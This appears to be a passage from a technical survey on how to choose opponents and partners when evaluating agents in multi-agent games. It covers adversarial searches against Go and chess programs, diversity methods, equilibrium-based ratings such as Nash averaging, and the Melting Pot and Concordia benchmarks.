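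Sometimes the learner never starts to improve. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and searched for opponents that could beat it at various stages of its training. They found some after 50,000 training steps, but none after 100,000 or more. They think the opponent never won a game, and so got no information about what to change. The program was still far from perfect, as it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. One remedy is to train the opponent against weaker versions of the program first, as Wang and colleagues did with their target.

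The results can also show that a search fell short. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a method that generates teammates with whom an agent does much worse than a best response would. For each teammate, it trains an approximate best response and calculates regret, which is the best response's reward minus the agent's. Regret can't be negative for a true best response, but in one task it was still negative after the eighth round. *ROTATE* attributes this partly to the agent having become more robust and partly to too little training. Robustness alone could only have lowered the regret to 0, so the approximate best response must have been inadequate.

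### Many failures instead of one

Training usually ends with one very damaging opponent, or several versions of the same one. To find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early adversary that did not yet use the ring trick. The new adversary learned to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Quality-diversity methods look for variety more systematically. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as evolutionary searches for solutions that are good and that differ from one another in behaviour, rather than in code or network structure. A common version divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each. For Go adversaries, the cells might depend on the length of the game and the size of the largest capture. The search randomly changes a copy of a stored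 adversary, has it play, and keeps it if its behaviour falls in an empty cell or if it does more damage than the adversary already there. Because the search keeps weak but unusual adversaries, it is less likely to get stuck on one strategy.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies this idea to trained agents in a method called MADRID. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts MADRID with the searches by Wang and Timbers and their colleagues, since it involves no training and doesn't depend on how the agent is built. But MADRID looks for settings in which an agent fails instead of training new opponents, so it gives less information about the lowest score that an opponent could force from the usual starting position.

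More varied agents can be weaker. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compares several variants of a search that produces both pursuers and evaders. Pursuers from the random variant covered 59% of the possible behaviours and won 41% of their games, while those from one of the ranking-based variants covered 50% and won 47%.

A tester who only wants a minimum score needs just the most damaging opponent, and the others are useful mainly for finding it. Properties that compare an agent's behaviour with different opponents or teammates require a set whose members differ in ways that affect the agent.

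### Partners that demand different responses

In a cooperative game, two partners can look very different and still require the same behaviour from the agent playing with them. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) calls such differences superficial. It counts two partners as really different only if no single policy is a best response to both.

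Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, developed this into an algorithm called L-BRDiv. Ideally, a tester would know the environment's minimum coverage set, which contains a best response to every possible partner but would no longer do so if any policy were removed. L-BRDiv searches for such policies together with partners that require them.

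One of their test games takes place on a grid with corners A, B, C and D. Two players each walk to a corner, and both get a reward that depends on the two corners:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response is always to go to the partner's corner, so the minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. Earlier methods train several agents, each with an intended partner, to make the intended pairs score high and all other pairs score low. In simplified form, the objective is the total reward of the intended pairs minus α times the total reward of the other pairs.

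This fails here. If four pairs go to the four different corners, the intended pairs earn 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 and the other combinations earn 48 in total, which gives 36 - 48α. If two pairs go to A and two go to B, the result is 40 - 40α. The second set scores higher for every α ≥ 0, although it contains A and B twice each and omits C and D.

L-BRDiv replaces the fixed penalty with conditions. Let R(i, j) be the average reward when agent i plays with the partner intended for agent j. The algorithm maximises the sum of all R(i, i), provided that for all different i and j

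$$R(i,i)\ge R(j,i)+\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(i,i)\ge R(i,j)+\tau$$

The number τ is small and positive. Under the left condition, no other agent does as well with partner i as agent i does. Under the right condition, agent i does best with its own partner. The set with two As and two Bs breaks both conditions, because the two agents that go to A are equally good with either A partner. The set with four different corners easily satisfies both, since an intended pair earns at least 8 and any other combination at most 6.

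To train neural networks under these conditions, the algorithm turns them into penalties with adjustable weights, known as Lagrange multipliers:

$$\sum_i R(i,i)+\sum_{i\ne j}\alpha_{ij}\big[R(i,i)-R(j,i)-\tau\big]+\sum_{i\ne j}\beta_{ij}\big[R(i,i)-R(i,j)-\tau\big]$$

The algorithm repeatedly picks an agent and a partner at random, lets them play, and updates its estimate of what such a pair earns. It then changes the policies to increase the whole expression. From time to time, it changes the weights α and β to decrease the expression, without letting them go below 0. If a condition is broken, its bracket is negative, so its weight grows and the policy updates put more emphasis on meeting the condition. Once the condition holds, the weight shrinks. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess a good α in advance.

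L-BRDiv found all four policies in the corner game, but neither of the two earlier methods did. In a repeated game with three actions, it found all three policies in the minimum coverage set, while the earlier methods found two. Every method found all four policies in a simpler corner game, where choosing different corners always gives 0. In the hardest task, collecting three objects together, there are six possible orders. L-BRDiv found five of them in three runs and four in another.

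Rahman and colleagues then trained an agent with each method's partners and tested it with unfamiliar, hand-written partners. The agents trained with L-BRDiv's partners did significantly better than the others in three of the four games and about as well in the simpler corner game.

We know how many policies L-BRDiv missed only because these games are small enough to list them all. The tester also has to choose the number of pairs beforehand, and so far the method works only for two players. Still, partners like these would be useful for measuring anticipation, because hand-picked opponents help there only if they require different responses.

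### Partners that sabotage the task

If the evaluated agent and its partner share their rewards, the minimum score is easy to find but not very informative about the evaluated agent. The partner only has to refuse to work, and then no change to the evaluated agent will raise the score.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much sabotage can distort a search for incompatible agents. In a simple kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents prepare meals together, the search found agents that earned 240 with their intended partners and 1.25 with others. The scores fell because the agents recognised an unfamiliar partner and stood in front of the plates, not because they had very different ways of working. With a rule against sabotage, agents also earned 240 with each other's partners, so the kitchen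 has little room for real differences.

They require the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy its teammate might have. This rules out standing in front of the plates, which is not a best response to any policy. To enforce the rule, they train the adversarial partner with a second agent, the manipulator. The partner tries only to maximise its reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator tries to teach the partner habits that lead to a low score with the evaluated agent. The manipulator does this by calculating how its own behaviour changes what the partner learns next. They discard the manipulator after training.

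In the same kitchen, this search found a partner with whom an agent earned 4.6 instead of 240. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to walk around each other clockwise, but the new partner walked counterclockwise. Both habits are reasonable, so this is a real weakness that a developer could address.

The rule doesn't make the search reliable. Lauffer and colleagues also tested an agent that had scored 0.98 with copies of itself in a coin-collecting game. When they searched for the rational partner that gave the agent its lowest score, the score fell only to 0.96. When they searched for a rational partner with whom a second agent does well and the tested agent does badly, it fell to 0.16. The first search therefore missed the minimum by at least 0.80, even though it minimised the score directly.

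Rahman and colleagues argue against excluding saboteurs because real teammates may behave like this, although in their own repeated game they withheld the information that sabotage would require. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also define the general minimum over all agents, including saboteurs. A tester could report two minimum scores, one for all partners and one for rational partners. These scores would be the same in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent that minimises the agent's reward also maximises its own.

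### Opponents written as code

A trained neural network can prove that an agent has a weakness, but it doesn't explain the weakness. Wang and colleagues needed a Go expert to work out what their adversary was doing. Language models can instead write an opponent as a program that people can read.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* starts with one program for playing a game. In each round, it calculates an equilibrium mixture of all the programs so far, shows a language model their code or a description of it, and prompts the model to write a program that beats the mixture. If the new program loses, the model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times. In another version, an evolutionary system keeps many variants and has the model modify the best ones. The mixture after 20 rounds is the agent.

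In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the versions of this method won by an average of 51 to 160 points per game against the 43 competition bots, and lost by 25 to 67 points to the bot that did best against them. The same loop with a neural network in place of the language model lost by 109 points on average, and by 423 to the bot that did best against it. The evolutionary version's worst loss was the smallest, at 25 points, but it varied by about 20 points between runs. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

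The worst loss here is still a maximum over a fixed list of bots. The method already contains a better test, since its loop repeatedly searches for a program that beats the current mixture. Running that step on the finished agent, with more attempts than usual, would give a separate bound on its exploitability, and the winning program would be a readable example of how to exploit it.

Other researchers use language models to build more varied collections of programs. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) compare a version that only improves its programs through competition, one that only looks for new behaviour, and one that does both. They consider the combined version the most promising, though both it and the purely competitive version produced better strategies than strong human-designed ones. In *PolicyEvolve*, Lv (2025) extends the approach to games with several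 players and keeps only the programs that perform well enough in each round.

Reading the evaluated agent's code is a large advantage, but an outside tester may not have access to it. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models have to reconstruct another agent's policy as code from its behaviour alone. The benchmark then tests whether they play better with the reconstruction. To find out what the agent would do in a given situation, the model has to design opponents that bring the situation about, because it can't ask the agent directly.

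### Extremes of a property

Most of these searches change the other agents to lower or raise one frozen agent's score. The ranges in the 2014 paper describe environments, so finding them requires changing the evaluated agents too. To find the general minimum of reward dependency, a tester could train the evaluated agent and its opponents together to lower it. The crude measure would be a poor guide for this training because it jumps between 0 and 1 without registering partial progress. A measure based on the size of the difference would work better.

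The Left maximum is harder to find because it is the lowest of many maxima, one for each set of opponents. Each step of the search for opponents therefore includes a complete search for evaluated agents.

If the property is the evaluated agent's reward, and one player's gain is the other's loss, the nested search amounts to solving the game. *Code-Space Response Oracles* tries to do this approximately. The order of choice doesn't matter here because the lowest maximum and the highest minimum both equal v\*, but this equality is not guaranteed for other properties.

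Errors are also harder to interpret in a nested search. The reported Left maximum is too high if the outer search misses a good set of opponents and too low if the inner search misses a good evaluated agent, so it is no longer a bound in either direction. The outer search will also tend to pick opponents for which the inner search fails, since these seem to allow only low values.

In the game with two buttons, for example, one opponent always presses the first button. Another does the same, but switches permanently to the second button if the evaluated agent opens with a particular sequence of 20 presses. An agent that knows the sequence can tell the two apart and can earn 1 against one and 0 against the other, so its reward dependency is 1. A learner that presses buttons at random will produce the sequence about once in a million attempts. Until then the opponents look like clones, and the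 search will return a reward dependency of 0. Without clones, the true Left maximum in this game is 1.

None of the searches described above calculates a Left maximum or Right minimum for any of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's social properties. Lauffer and colleagues come closest in method, because their manipulator also must account for how another agent will learn in response. They save computation by looking only a few learning steps ahead instead of training the other agent from scratch each time. But their inner search is for a best response, not for the highest value of a property.

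Without such a shortcut, the compute for one inner search is multiplied by the number of opponent sets tried. Even if each inner search took as little compute as the first attack on KataGo, trying 1,000 sets of opponents would take 20,400 processor days, more than KataGo's own training. A tester who has enough compute only for short inner searches should at least run a much longer one on the best set of opponents found. If the longer search finds an evaluated agent with a higher value, the reported Left maximum was too low for that set, and the outer search has to continue.

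## Weighting agents instead of taking extremes

Searching for extreme opponents takes a lot of computing and may find one that no agent will ever meet outside the test. A tester can instead weight each participant by some rule and report the weighted average. This is an improvement only if the rule is less arbitrary than the tester's own preferences, so the main proposals derive the weights from how well the agents do against one another.

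### Weights from repeated selection

The difficulty of a multi-agent test depends on how able the opponents are, and measuring their ability requires another test with opponents. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) avoided this circularity with a recursion that starts from very simple agents. They called the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace.

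1. Draw an environment and a fixed number of agents at random. Anything whose shortest description is K bits long has probability 2^(-K), as in Legg and Hutter's measure.
2. Let the agents interact for one step and update each agent's average reward R.
3. Remove each agent with a probability that falls as R rises, and draw a new agent to replace it.
4. With a small fixed probability, replace the environment too, but keep the agents.
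5. Go back to step 2. After i rounds, the chances of finding each agent in the population give the distribution of degree i.

For the probability of removal, they suggest

$$d(R)=\delta\,\frac{1-R}{2}+\varepsilon$$

where δ and ε are small numbers. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the best possible average of 1 has a 1% chance of removal in each round, and an agent with an average of -1 has an 11% chance. Changing the environment now and then favours agents that can deal with other agents over agents that merely suit one environment.

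Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, give an explicit recursion for matching pennies. Let M_i(π) be the weight of agent π in round i, and Υ_i(π) its average score against opponents drawn with those weights. Then

$$M_i(\pi)=\frac{r\,M_{i-1}(\pi)+(1-r)\,\Upsilon_{i-1}(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'}\big[r\,M_{i-1}(\pi')+(1-r)\,\Upsilon_{i-1}(\pi')\big]}$$

The number r, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights change. The scores have to run from 0 to 1 here, because with rewards of -1 and 1 a weight could become negative.

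The same paper describes three simple players of matching pennies, which we can call X, Y and Z. Y beats X, X beats Z, and Y draws with Z. X always makes the same move, so suppose it starts with the largest weight. With 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw (including a game against a copy) and r = 1/2, the first two rounds give:

| Agent | Starting weight | First score | Weight after one round | Weight after two rounds |
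|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If the same three agents stay in every round, their weights approach 0.28, 0.46 and 0.26 whatever values they start at, because each round applies the same table of results to the weights and rescales them.

The start matters much more when agents have to be drawn from all possible programs. The process has no mutation or inheritance, so it can only promote agents that it draws. An agent whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long is drawn about once in 10³⁰¹ tries. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and no program can find the shortest description of every agent.

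Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution is uncomputable and leaves many choices open. In practice, they would put existing agents into a set of environments, keep the best scorers, add new agents and repeat. This is feasible, but the weights then depend on which agents people have already written, as in a library of prisoner's dilemma strategies. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later remarked that it was not easy to get from this recursion to a definition of social intelligence or a way of building tests for it.

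The recursion also favours duplicates, because each copy adds its own score. If two copies of X start with a weight of 0.25 each, instead of one X with 0.5, their combined weight after one round is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the single X.

### What duplicates do to an average

Plain averages have the same weakness. For example, the rock-heavy player of rock-paper-scissors scores 0 against constant rock and 1/4 against constant scissors, so its average is 1/8 and its minimum is 0. If the tester adds a second copy of constant scissors, the average rises to 1/6, and with nine copies in all it rises to 0.225. The minimum stays at 0 because repeating an entry never changes the smallest or largest one.

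A new kind of opponent can change both the average and the minimum. With one opponent for each of the three moves, the average is 0 and the minimum is -1/4.

Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, are no harder to manipulate. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that anyone can raise an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an agent that it beats. Elo also can't represent cycles, such as one found in a set of results for Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. The Elo ratings for these programs wrongly predicted that the value version would beat Zen in 58% of games.

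### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which calculates the weights from the table of results. For each pair of agents, they take the logarithm of the odds of winning, log(p/(1 - p)). This is 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning.

They then imagine a game between two players who each choose a mixture of agents, with the average log-odds as the reward. A mixture that no other mixture beats is a Nash equilibrium of this game. An agent's Nash average is its average result against the equilibrium mixture.

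Suppose three agents represent rock, paper and scissors, and each wins 99% of its games against the one it should beat. The equilibrium gives each a weight of 1/3, and every agent has a rating of 0. The plain averages are also 0. Here is what happens when someone adds a copy of paper:

| | Rock | Paper | Copy of paper | Scissors | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | -4.6 | -4.6 | 4.6 | -1.15 | 0 |
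| **Paper** | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | -4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copy of paper** | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | -4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | -4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |

The plain average ranks scissors first only because scissors now has two papers to beat. The new equilibrium gives rock and scissors 1/3 each and splits the remaining third between the two papers. Rock's rating is therefore 4.6/3 - 4.6/6 - 4.6/6 = 0, as before.

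The copy changes nothing because it has the same results as the original, so only their combined weight matters. Adding the two weights turns any equilibrium with the copy into an equilibrium without it, and every agent has the same average result against both equilibria.

This reasoning is complete only if there is one equilibrium before the copy is added. When there are several, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the weight most evenly, and a copy can affect that choice. For example, suppose A and B draw with each other, while C has log-odds of -1 against A and -3 against B. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The most even one gives each of them 1/2, so C's rating is -2. With a copy of B added, the most even equilibrium gives 1/3 each to A, B and the copy, and C's rating falls to -7/3. The theorem in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that copies never matter therefore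 needs an exception for cases like this.

Small differences in the results can also change the ratings a lot. In one of the paper's examples, three agents form a cycle in which the third barely beats the first, and all three have a rating of 0. If the third instead barely loses to the first, all the weight moves to the first agent, and the second agent's rating drops to about -1.5.

The method also works when one player chooses agents and the other chooses tasks that are hard for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, where the best programs were thought to have overtaken people. Human players tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

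*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that this method can judge agents on just a few tasks, even when results for many more are available. It also objects that ignoring copies of tasks leaves testers no way to make important tasks count for more. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that their method takes control away from the user and that its weights are only as good as the agents and tasks it starts from.

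### More players and language models

Nash averaging is limited to two players with opposite interests. In other games, different equilibria can give the players different rewards, and even one equilibrium may be too hard to compute. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this setting, a mediator draws a combination of choices for all the players from a known distribution σ, and each player can either follow the mediator or commit in advance to one fixed choice. σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing.

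The deviation rating of a choice a′ is the expected change in player p's reward from committing to it:

$$r_p(a')=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big]$$

Here G_p is the player's reward, a is the combination that the mediator draws, and a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it. Ratings are never above 0, and higher is better. To choose σ, the method minimises the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. Each round is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

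A copied choice only repeats a number already in the list, so the largest number stays the same. Copies therefore don't change deviation ratings, for the same reason that they don't change a minimum score. In the example with A, B and C, C's deviation rating is -3 with or without the copy of B.

Marris and colleagues tried this on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. When most of the population played something close to paper, the plain average favoured scissors, while all the deviation ratings stayed equal. But when they removed the agents that mostly played scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper had the advantage. The ratings can therefore stay the same when the number of agents of one kind changes, but they still depend on which kinds are present.

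Another experiment started with eight random policies for each player and repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter with new random ones. In a game with opposite interests, the population moved closer to an equilibrium with either plain averages or deviation ratings. In a game with partly shared interests, it did so only with deviation ratings.

They also rated language models from 2024 on the 18 tasks of the Livebench benchmark. They treated this as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a task that separates those models. Four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was particularly good at a different task, so an overall winner would have depended on how much each task counted.

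#### An attack with copied prompts

Copies are a practical concern for public leaderboards of language models, because some let anyone submit any prompt any number of times. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that exploits this, using 17 models and 500 prompts. They added increasing numbers of copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 extra prompts, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500.

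Liu and colleagues replace the usual measure of evenness with one that counts an original and its identically behaving copies as one group. The most even mixture then gives each group the same total weight. This deals with the problem Nash averaging has when there are several equilibria. When they went back to the usual measure, the copies changed the ranking again. They give no guarantee for prompts that are merely similar, but the ranking changed only gradually in their tests.

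The ranking is less trustworthy than its stability. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge that compared the models' answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have preferred its own. The ranking also depended on the kind of equilibrium used. Liu and colleagues' version of a Nash equilibrium separated the best models, while a coarse correlated equilibrium tied three of them for first place.

In a separate simulation, developers submitted whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models specialised in the skill that the prompts tested most often when Elo ratings were used, but improved across all the skills with equilibrium ratings.

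Voting methods offer partial protection against copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that one such method, Ranked Pairs, keeps the same winner when someone copies a candidate. But copied prompts are like extra votes, which voting methods are supposed to count. Liu and colleagues consider this partial protection insufficient for an open leaderboard. However, if a thousand people independently ask the same question, the repetition shows that many people care about the answer, and a rating that ignores copies loses this information.

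### Properties that compare participants

Taking extremes loses its advantage when a property, such as reward dependency, compares participants with each other. The rock-heavy player earns different rewards against constant rock and constant scissors, so its reward dependency with these two opponents is 1.

Adding a copy of constant scissors gives three pairs of opponents, and the rewards differ in two of them, so the average over pairs falls from 1 to 2/3. The minimum falls from 1 to 0, the full width of the range, because the two identical opponents give the same reward. This is why clones produced so many of the zeros in the Left ranges.

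Splitting the weight between the copies is not enough to repair the average. With weights of 1/2 for rock and 1/4 for each scissors player, the weighted share of pairs with different rewards is 4/5, still below 1. This is because the definition excludes pairs of an opponent with itself, so the original scissors player formed no pair with equal rewards, but its two copies do. If the tester instead draws two opponents independently by weight, allowing repeats, the chance of different rewards is 1/2 both before and after the copying. Copying then does not change the property's value, although its maximum is below 1 for any finite set of opponents.

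### Choosing between the three

Extremes, uniform averages and equilibrium weights rest on different assumptions, so a tester should choose between them according to what the result is for.

| Method | Assumption | What the number hides | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes | The search has found the most extreme participants | How common those participants are | How low or high can the result go? |
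| Uniform average | The list contains each kind of participant in the right proportion | Rare but very bad results | What happens on average with this list? |
| Equilibrium weights | Participants choose strategically, and every important kind is on the list | Results against participants with no weight | How does an agent do against the mixture that is hardest to beat? |

Extremes are best when someone may be looking for a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock, the rock-heavy player and a uniformly random player all average 0 against three opponents that each always play a different move. Equilibrium weights also give all three players a rating of 0. Only their minimum scores, -1, -1/4 and 0, show that the first two are exploitable.

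A minimum can badly underrate a strong agent. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* discusses a scale that ranks agents by the hardest class of opponents they can defeat without exception. An agent that plays like a champion but deliberately loses to one weak opponent would be placed in the lowest class, and the paper suggests that people might be placed there too. If the champion beats all 100 opponents, this agent beats 99 and averages 0.98, which describes it much better than its minimum of -1.

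A uniform average makes most sense when the list is a random sample of the participants an agent will meet. In that case, duplicates belong in the list. If 90 of a chess club's 100 members play the same opening, a newcomer needs to be good against that opening, and a method that counts the 90 as one player will give it too little weight.

On an open list, the number of copies of a strategy may reflect only who submitted what. EasyGo and Fool Me Forever are identical strategies in the prisoner's dilemma library, so a uniform average counts the same strategy twice because two people submitted it. Equilibrium weights are better here, especially if participants can abandon strategies that do badly. They are less suitable for predicting results against people who keep making the same mistakes.

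Nash averaging and its successors rate agents, tasks and prompts. A tester could also use equilibrium weights to calculate a property of an environment, such as its reward dependency, but the value might then rise or fall whenever someone added a new kind of agent. Adding agents can only lower a minimum score or raise a maximum one, so later discoveries can't overturn the bound from an incomplete search.

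## Test populations in current multi-agent benchmarks

Anyone who runs a multi-agent benchmark must choose who fills the slots not taken by the evaluated agents. Current benchmarks don't report a general minimum or maximum for any property. Most report an average score, but some scale their scores between two reference points that resemble a minimum and a maximum, and some publish enough detail for readers to find the lowest and highest scores themselves.

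### Melting Pot's bots

A benchmark can add tests without adding games by pairing the tested agents with new co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes about 85 test scenarios made this way from 21 environments. The second version of Melting Pot has over 250 scenarios in more than 50 environments. Developers may train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but not with the bots used as co-players in the test.

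One environment, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 players who plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster when more of the plants have the same colour. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other berry. In one scenario, four evaluated agents that prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green, so the agents have to accept green berries. In another, the bots mostly plant red, which matches the same four agents' preference. The rules are the same in both scenarios, so a difference in score comes from the bots.

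The evaluated agents are a minority in some scenarios and a majority in others, and the 2021 version includes scenarios where copies of one agent fill every slot. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. The number of copies can matter a lot, since one greedy agent may do little harm to a shared resource that ten would destroy.

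Melting Pot trains its bots with reinforcement learning. A designer decides how a bot should behave and rewards it for certain events in the game. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and connects them with a short program. For example, one bot in the game Clean Up cleans a polluted river only if other players are cleaning it. Each candidate then plays 10 to 30 games, and the designers reject it if it doesn't behave as intended. The bots are therefore much like archetypes, except that training supplies the details of their behaviour. A person still chose the types, and nobody searched for the bots that would lower a score the most.

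Even so, testing with the bots revealed weaknesses that had not shown up in training. In two of the games, agents trained to increase everyone's reward did about as well among themselves as agents trained to increase their own. But when the agents trained to increase everyone's reward played with unfamiliar bots, their scores fell closer to those of a random agent, because they had learned only to cooperate and the bots could exploit them.

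### Scores above the top of the scale

Rewards in different games are not comparable, so Melting Pot converts them to a scale on which the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. To make the scale meaningful, it adds two reference agents. One acts at random, and the other, called an exploiter, trains for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself, with the scenario's bots.

An exploiter is an approximate best response to the bots in one scenario. Even a perfect one would give only the highest reward possible with those bots, whereas the general maximum covers all possible bots. The exploiters are also far from perfect. *Melting Pot 2.0* lists eleven scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and five more in which it beat the random agent only after the designers changed the training algorithm.

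Leibo and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that some bots are so strong that a beginner learns little from playing them, while agents that train together always have opponents of about their own level. The second is that in games that require cooperation, several exploiters in the same scenario reduce each other's rewards because each pursues only its own. In such cases, a score of 1 may only mean that the other agents were worse.

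The bottom of the scale has similar problems. Finding the lowest reward an agent can get would require training an agent to lower its own reward, which is different from acting at random. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents seemed to do well, although none of them had learned to cooperate. For example, if a random agent gets -100 and the best agent gets 10, an agent that gets 0 has a scaled score of 100/110, or 0.91.

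*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 scenarios in four environments. The organisers set 0 and 1 at the worst and best results from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Eight teams scored above 1 on average, so the top of the scale was not a maximum.

The 51 scenarios were also only partly secret. Teams never saw the bots' code, but during a ten-day practice phase they received their scores on twelve of the scenarios, almost a quarter of the final test, and could find out which changes to their agents raised those scores.

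### What the high scorers lacked

An average over 51 scenarios doesn't show which co-players an agent has trouble with. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to work this out from the contest results. The 26 entries they analysed had an average scaled score of about 1.2, above the supposed top of the scale.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. There were 16 such labels. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands that went with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they then estimated seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and a base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario, on a new scale from 0 to 1, is a product with one factor for each demand:

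$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here δ_j is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise, so the factor is θ_j when the demand is present and ρ when it is absent.

For example, one of Team 1's entries has a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416. One of Team 4's entries has a base chance of 0.806 and a reciprocity of 0.834. The formula gives these expected scores:

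| Scenario | Team 1's entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| No demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Team 1's entry does better when a scenario makes no social demands, and Team 4's does better when it requires reciprocity.

The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success when there are no demands, but the formula raises it to the seventh power. A base chance of 0.85 gives an expected score of 0.32, and one of 0.76 gives 0.15, so small differences in the base chance produce large differences in the expected score.

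High-scoring entries had high base chances, but some were worse than lower-scoring ones at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure, possibly because few scenarios required these. The winning team hand-wrote a separate strategy for each environment. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. An average over the scenarios would reward those gains as much as it rewards cooperation.

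The better these profiles predict scores, the more one can trust them. For most entries, they did better than predicting the entry's mean score. XGBoost and TabPFN, two machine-learning methods that don't produce readable profiles, were slightly more accurate. For several entries no method predicted well, so the paper interprets only profiles that explain more than a quarter of the variance in the test data.

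The test was also fairly easy. Most entries had 816 data points, 16 for each scenario, with each point averaged over five games. The researchers held back 163 of these points for testing. Since 163 is not a multiple of 16, they can't have held back only whole scenarios, and most of the test points probably came from scenarios that also appeared in the training data. The profiles may therefore be worse at predicting scores with new co-players than they were in this test.

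No model is needed to find an entry's minimum score over the 51 scenarios. The data are public, so anyone can look up the scenario in which the entry did worst.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results of a 2024 contest that applied Melting Pot's design to language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based simulator. The 25 teams wrote agents for five kinds of situation, such as merchants haggling over fruit or workers deciding whether to strike. A language model called the game master determined what happened after each action. The teams supplied only the code around the agents' language model, such as code that gave it a memory. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams with bigger budgets couldn't use a better one.

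The organisers tested the agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The organisers wrote the co-players themselves, modelling them on common human behaviour such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. Many teams' agents did much worse in these scenarios than in the public ones.

Scores run from a scenario's theoretical minimum to its theoretical maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, which the paper says leaves considerable room for progress. There may be less room, because the theoretical maximum might be unreachable with the co-players in question. For example, if a merchant never lowers the price, even a perfect negotiator can't get the best deal the rules allow.

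Concordia's upper reference point thus has the opposite fault to Melting Pot's. Apart from measurement noise, the highest possible score with given co-players lies between the best score any agent has achieved with them and the theoretical maximum. A benchmark could report both bounds. If an exploiter reached 0.60 in a Concordia scenario with a theoretical maximum of 1, an agent that scored 0.43 would have between 0.17 and 0.57 left to gain.

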